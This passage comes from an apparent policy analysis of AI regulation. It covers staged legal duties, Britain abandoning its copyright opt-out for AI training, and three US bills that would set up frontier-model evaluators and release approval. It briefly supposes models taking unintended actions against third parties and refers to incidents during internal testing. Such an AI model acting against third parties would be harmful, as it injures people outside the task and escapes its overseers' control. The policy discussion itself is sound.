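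Legislators can also write into a law the conditions that start a duty. For instance, a marking duty could begin once an independent laboratory confirms that a detector recognises 90% of marked pictures after cropping and wrongly flags no more than one real photograph in 10,000. If no detector has passed by a fixed date, the duty would begin anyway, and the regulator would set the threshold. The Commission's original plan for high-risk AI worked roughly like this, except that it never defined what the standards had to achieve, and the Commission itself would have decided whether they were ready.

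Phasing in legal duties makes sense only where compliance cannot yet be measured. Anyone can already check whether a company has published a required document, so there is no reason to delay the duty to publish. Record-keeping should also start at once, because the later phases depend on the records.

### What evidence would decide between them

The history gives some support to both sides. Do Not Track was a tool without a binding duty, and it failed. The TDM opt-out has been a legal right since 2019 and still has no agreed format, so a right doesn't reliably produce a tool. Global Privacy Control had both a common signal and a binding law from early on, and it did better, although many sites still failed to record the opt-out. The cases differ in how much money was at stake and how hard officials tried, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

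The EU's deadlines will allow a better comparison. General-purpose AI providers had to comply before any harmonised standard existed, while high-risk systems are meant to have standards by December 2027. If inspectors in 2028 find fewer breaches and fewer disputes about what the rules mean among high-risk systems, that would be evidence that waiting helped. If the standards appear only in the last weeks before the deadline, the deadline probably got them finished, and an earlier one might have worked as well.

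Regulators could measure false assurance by re-examining a random sample of companies that passed their first check, this time more thoroughly. If many fail the second check, the first came too early or was too easy. Regulators would have to publish the clean results as well as the breaches, which the AI Office does not yet generally do. Testing the argument about small firms requires different data, such as how many leave the market when a duty begins and how many return when a standard makes compliance cheaper.

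### Britain drops its opt-out plan

The British government had to decide whether to adopt a right with a known enforcement problem. It consulted on four options: leaving copyright law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, allowing all data mining, or allowing it unless the copyright holder opts out. It preferred the opt-out at first, but on 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option".

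The government cited thin evidence and the different directions other countries were taking, according to DLA Piper (2026). Creators' opposition must have mattered too. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that only 3% of more than 10,000 respondents supported the opt-out, though people who answer a consultation aren't a random sample of the public. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the parliamentary committee that studied the plan, called it "unworkable" and unfair to individual copyright holders in a statement reposted in Currier's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

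Companies therefore still need a licence to copy protected works for commercial AI training in the UK, as Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains. Under this rule, a British photographer doesn't have to state an opt-out or prove what the website looked like on the day of copying. But the photographer still can't tell whether a company used the picture, and also has to show that the copying took place in Britain. Getty Images, a far better-funded claimant, dropped its claim about training against Stability AI in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there.

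Waiting has thus left copyright holders with a stronger right on paper than the opt-out would have given them, but the same gap remains in the middle of the enforcement chain. The government plans to gather more evidence on transparency, licensing and enforcement, according to Osborne Clarke. The work on transparency and enforcement could help close that gap, whichever copyright rule Britain eventually chooses.

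### Three bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ most in who would look for breaches.

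| Bill | Who would look | How | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | A weak safety plan that the company follows faithfully |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Assessment before the government approves a release | Accidents during internal testing |
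| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests against government standards before internal or public use | Problems that appear only after the tests |

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's independent audits, incident reports and uniform national rules meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Its verifiers could catch a company that breaks its own promises, but without a federal standard they would struggle to object to one that promises very little. SB 53 has the same weakness.

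Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which largely avoids the problem of detection. The company would have to show that its model is safe, and an unapproved release would be obvious. But approval at release would come too late to prevent incidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The strength of a release requirement also depends on the staff and tools of the office that administers it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar plan, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would need enough of both to keep up with every new frontier model. It adds that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing.

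The SAFE AI Act takes the government route. Its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". Evaluators who work inside a company can read its logs and talk to its engineers, so they have the best chance of seeing an incident that the company doesn't report. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations inspectors at power plants, and limits how long each one stays so that they don't get too close to the staff.

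The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This would give victims a reason to investigate, but only if they realise an AI system was involved.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it became law in January 2027. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but the evaluators best placed to report a danger would not yet be in the companies, so the secretary would depend mainly on developers, whistleblowers and victims to learn of it. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, who could cover part of this gap if the companies gave them enough access.
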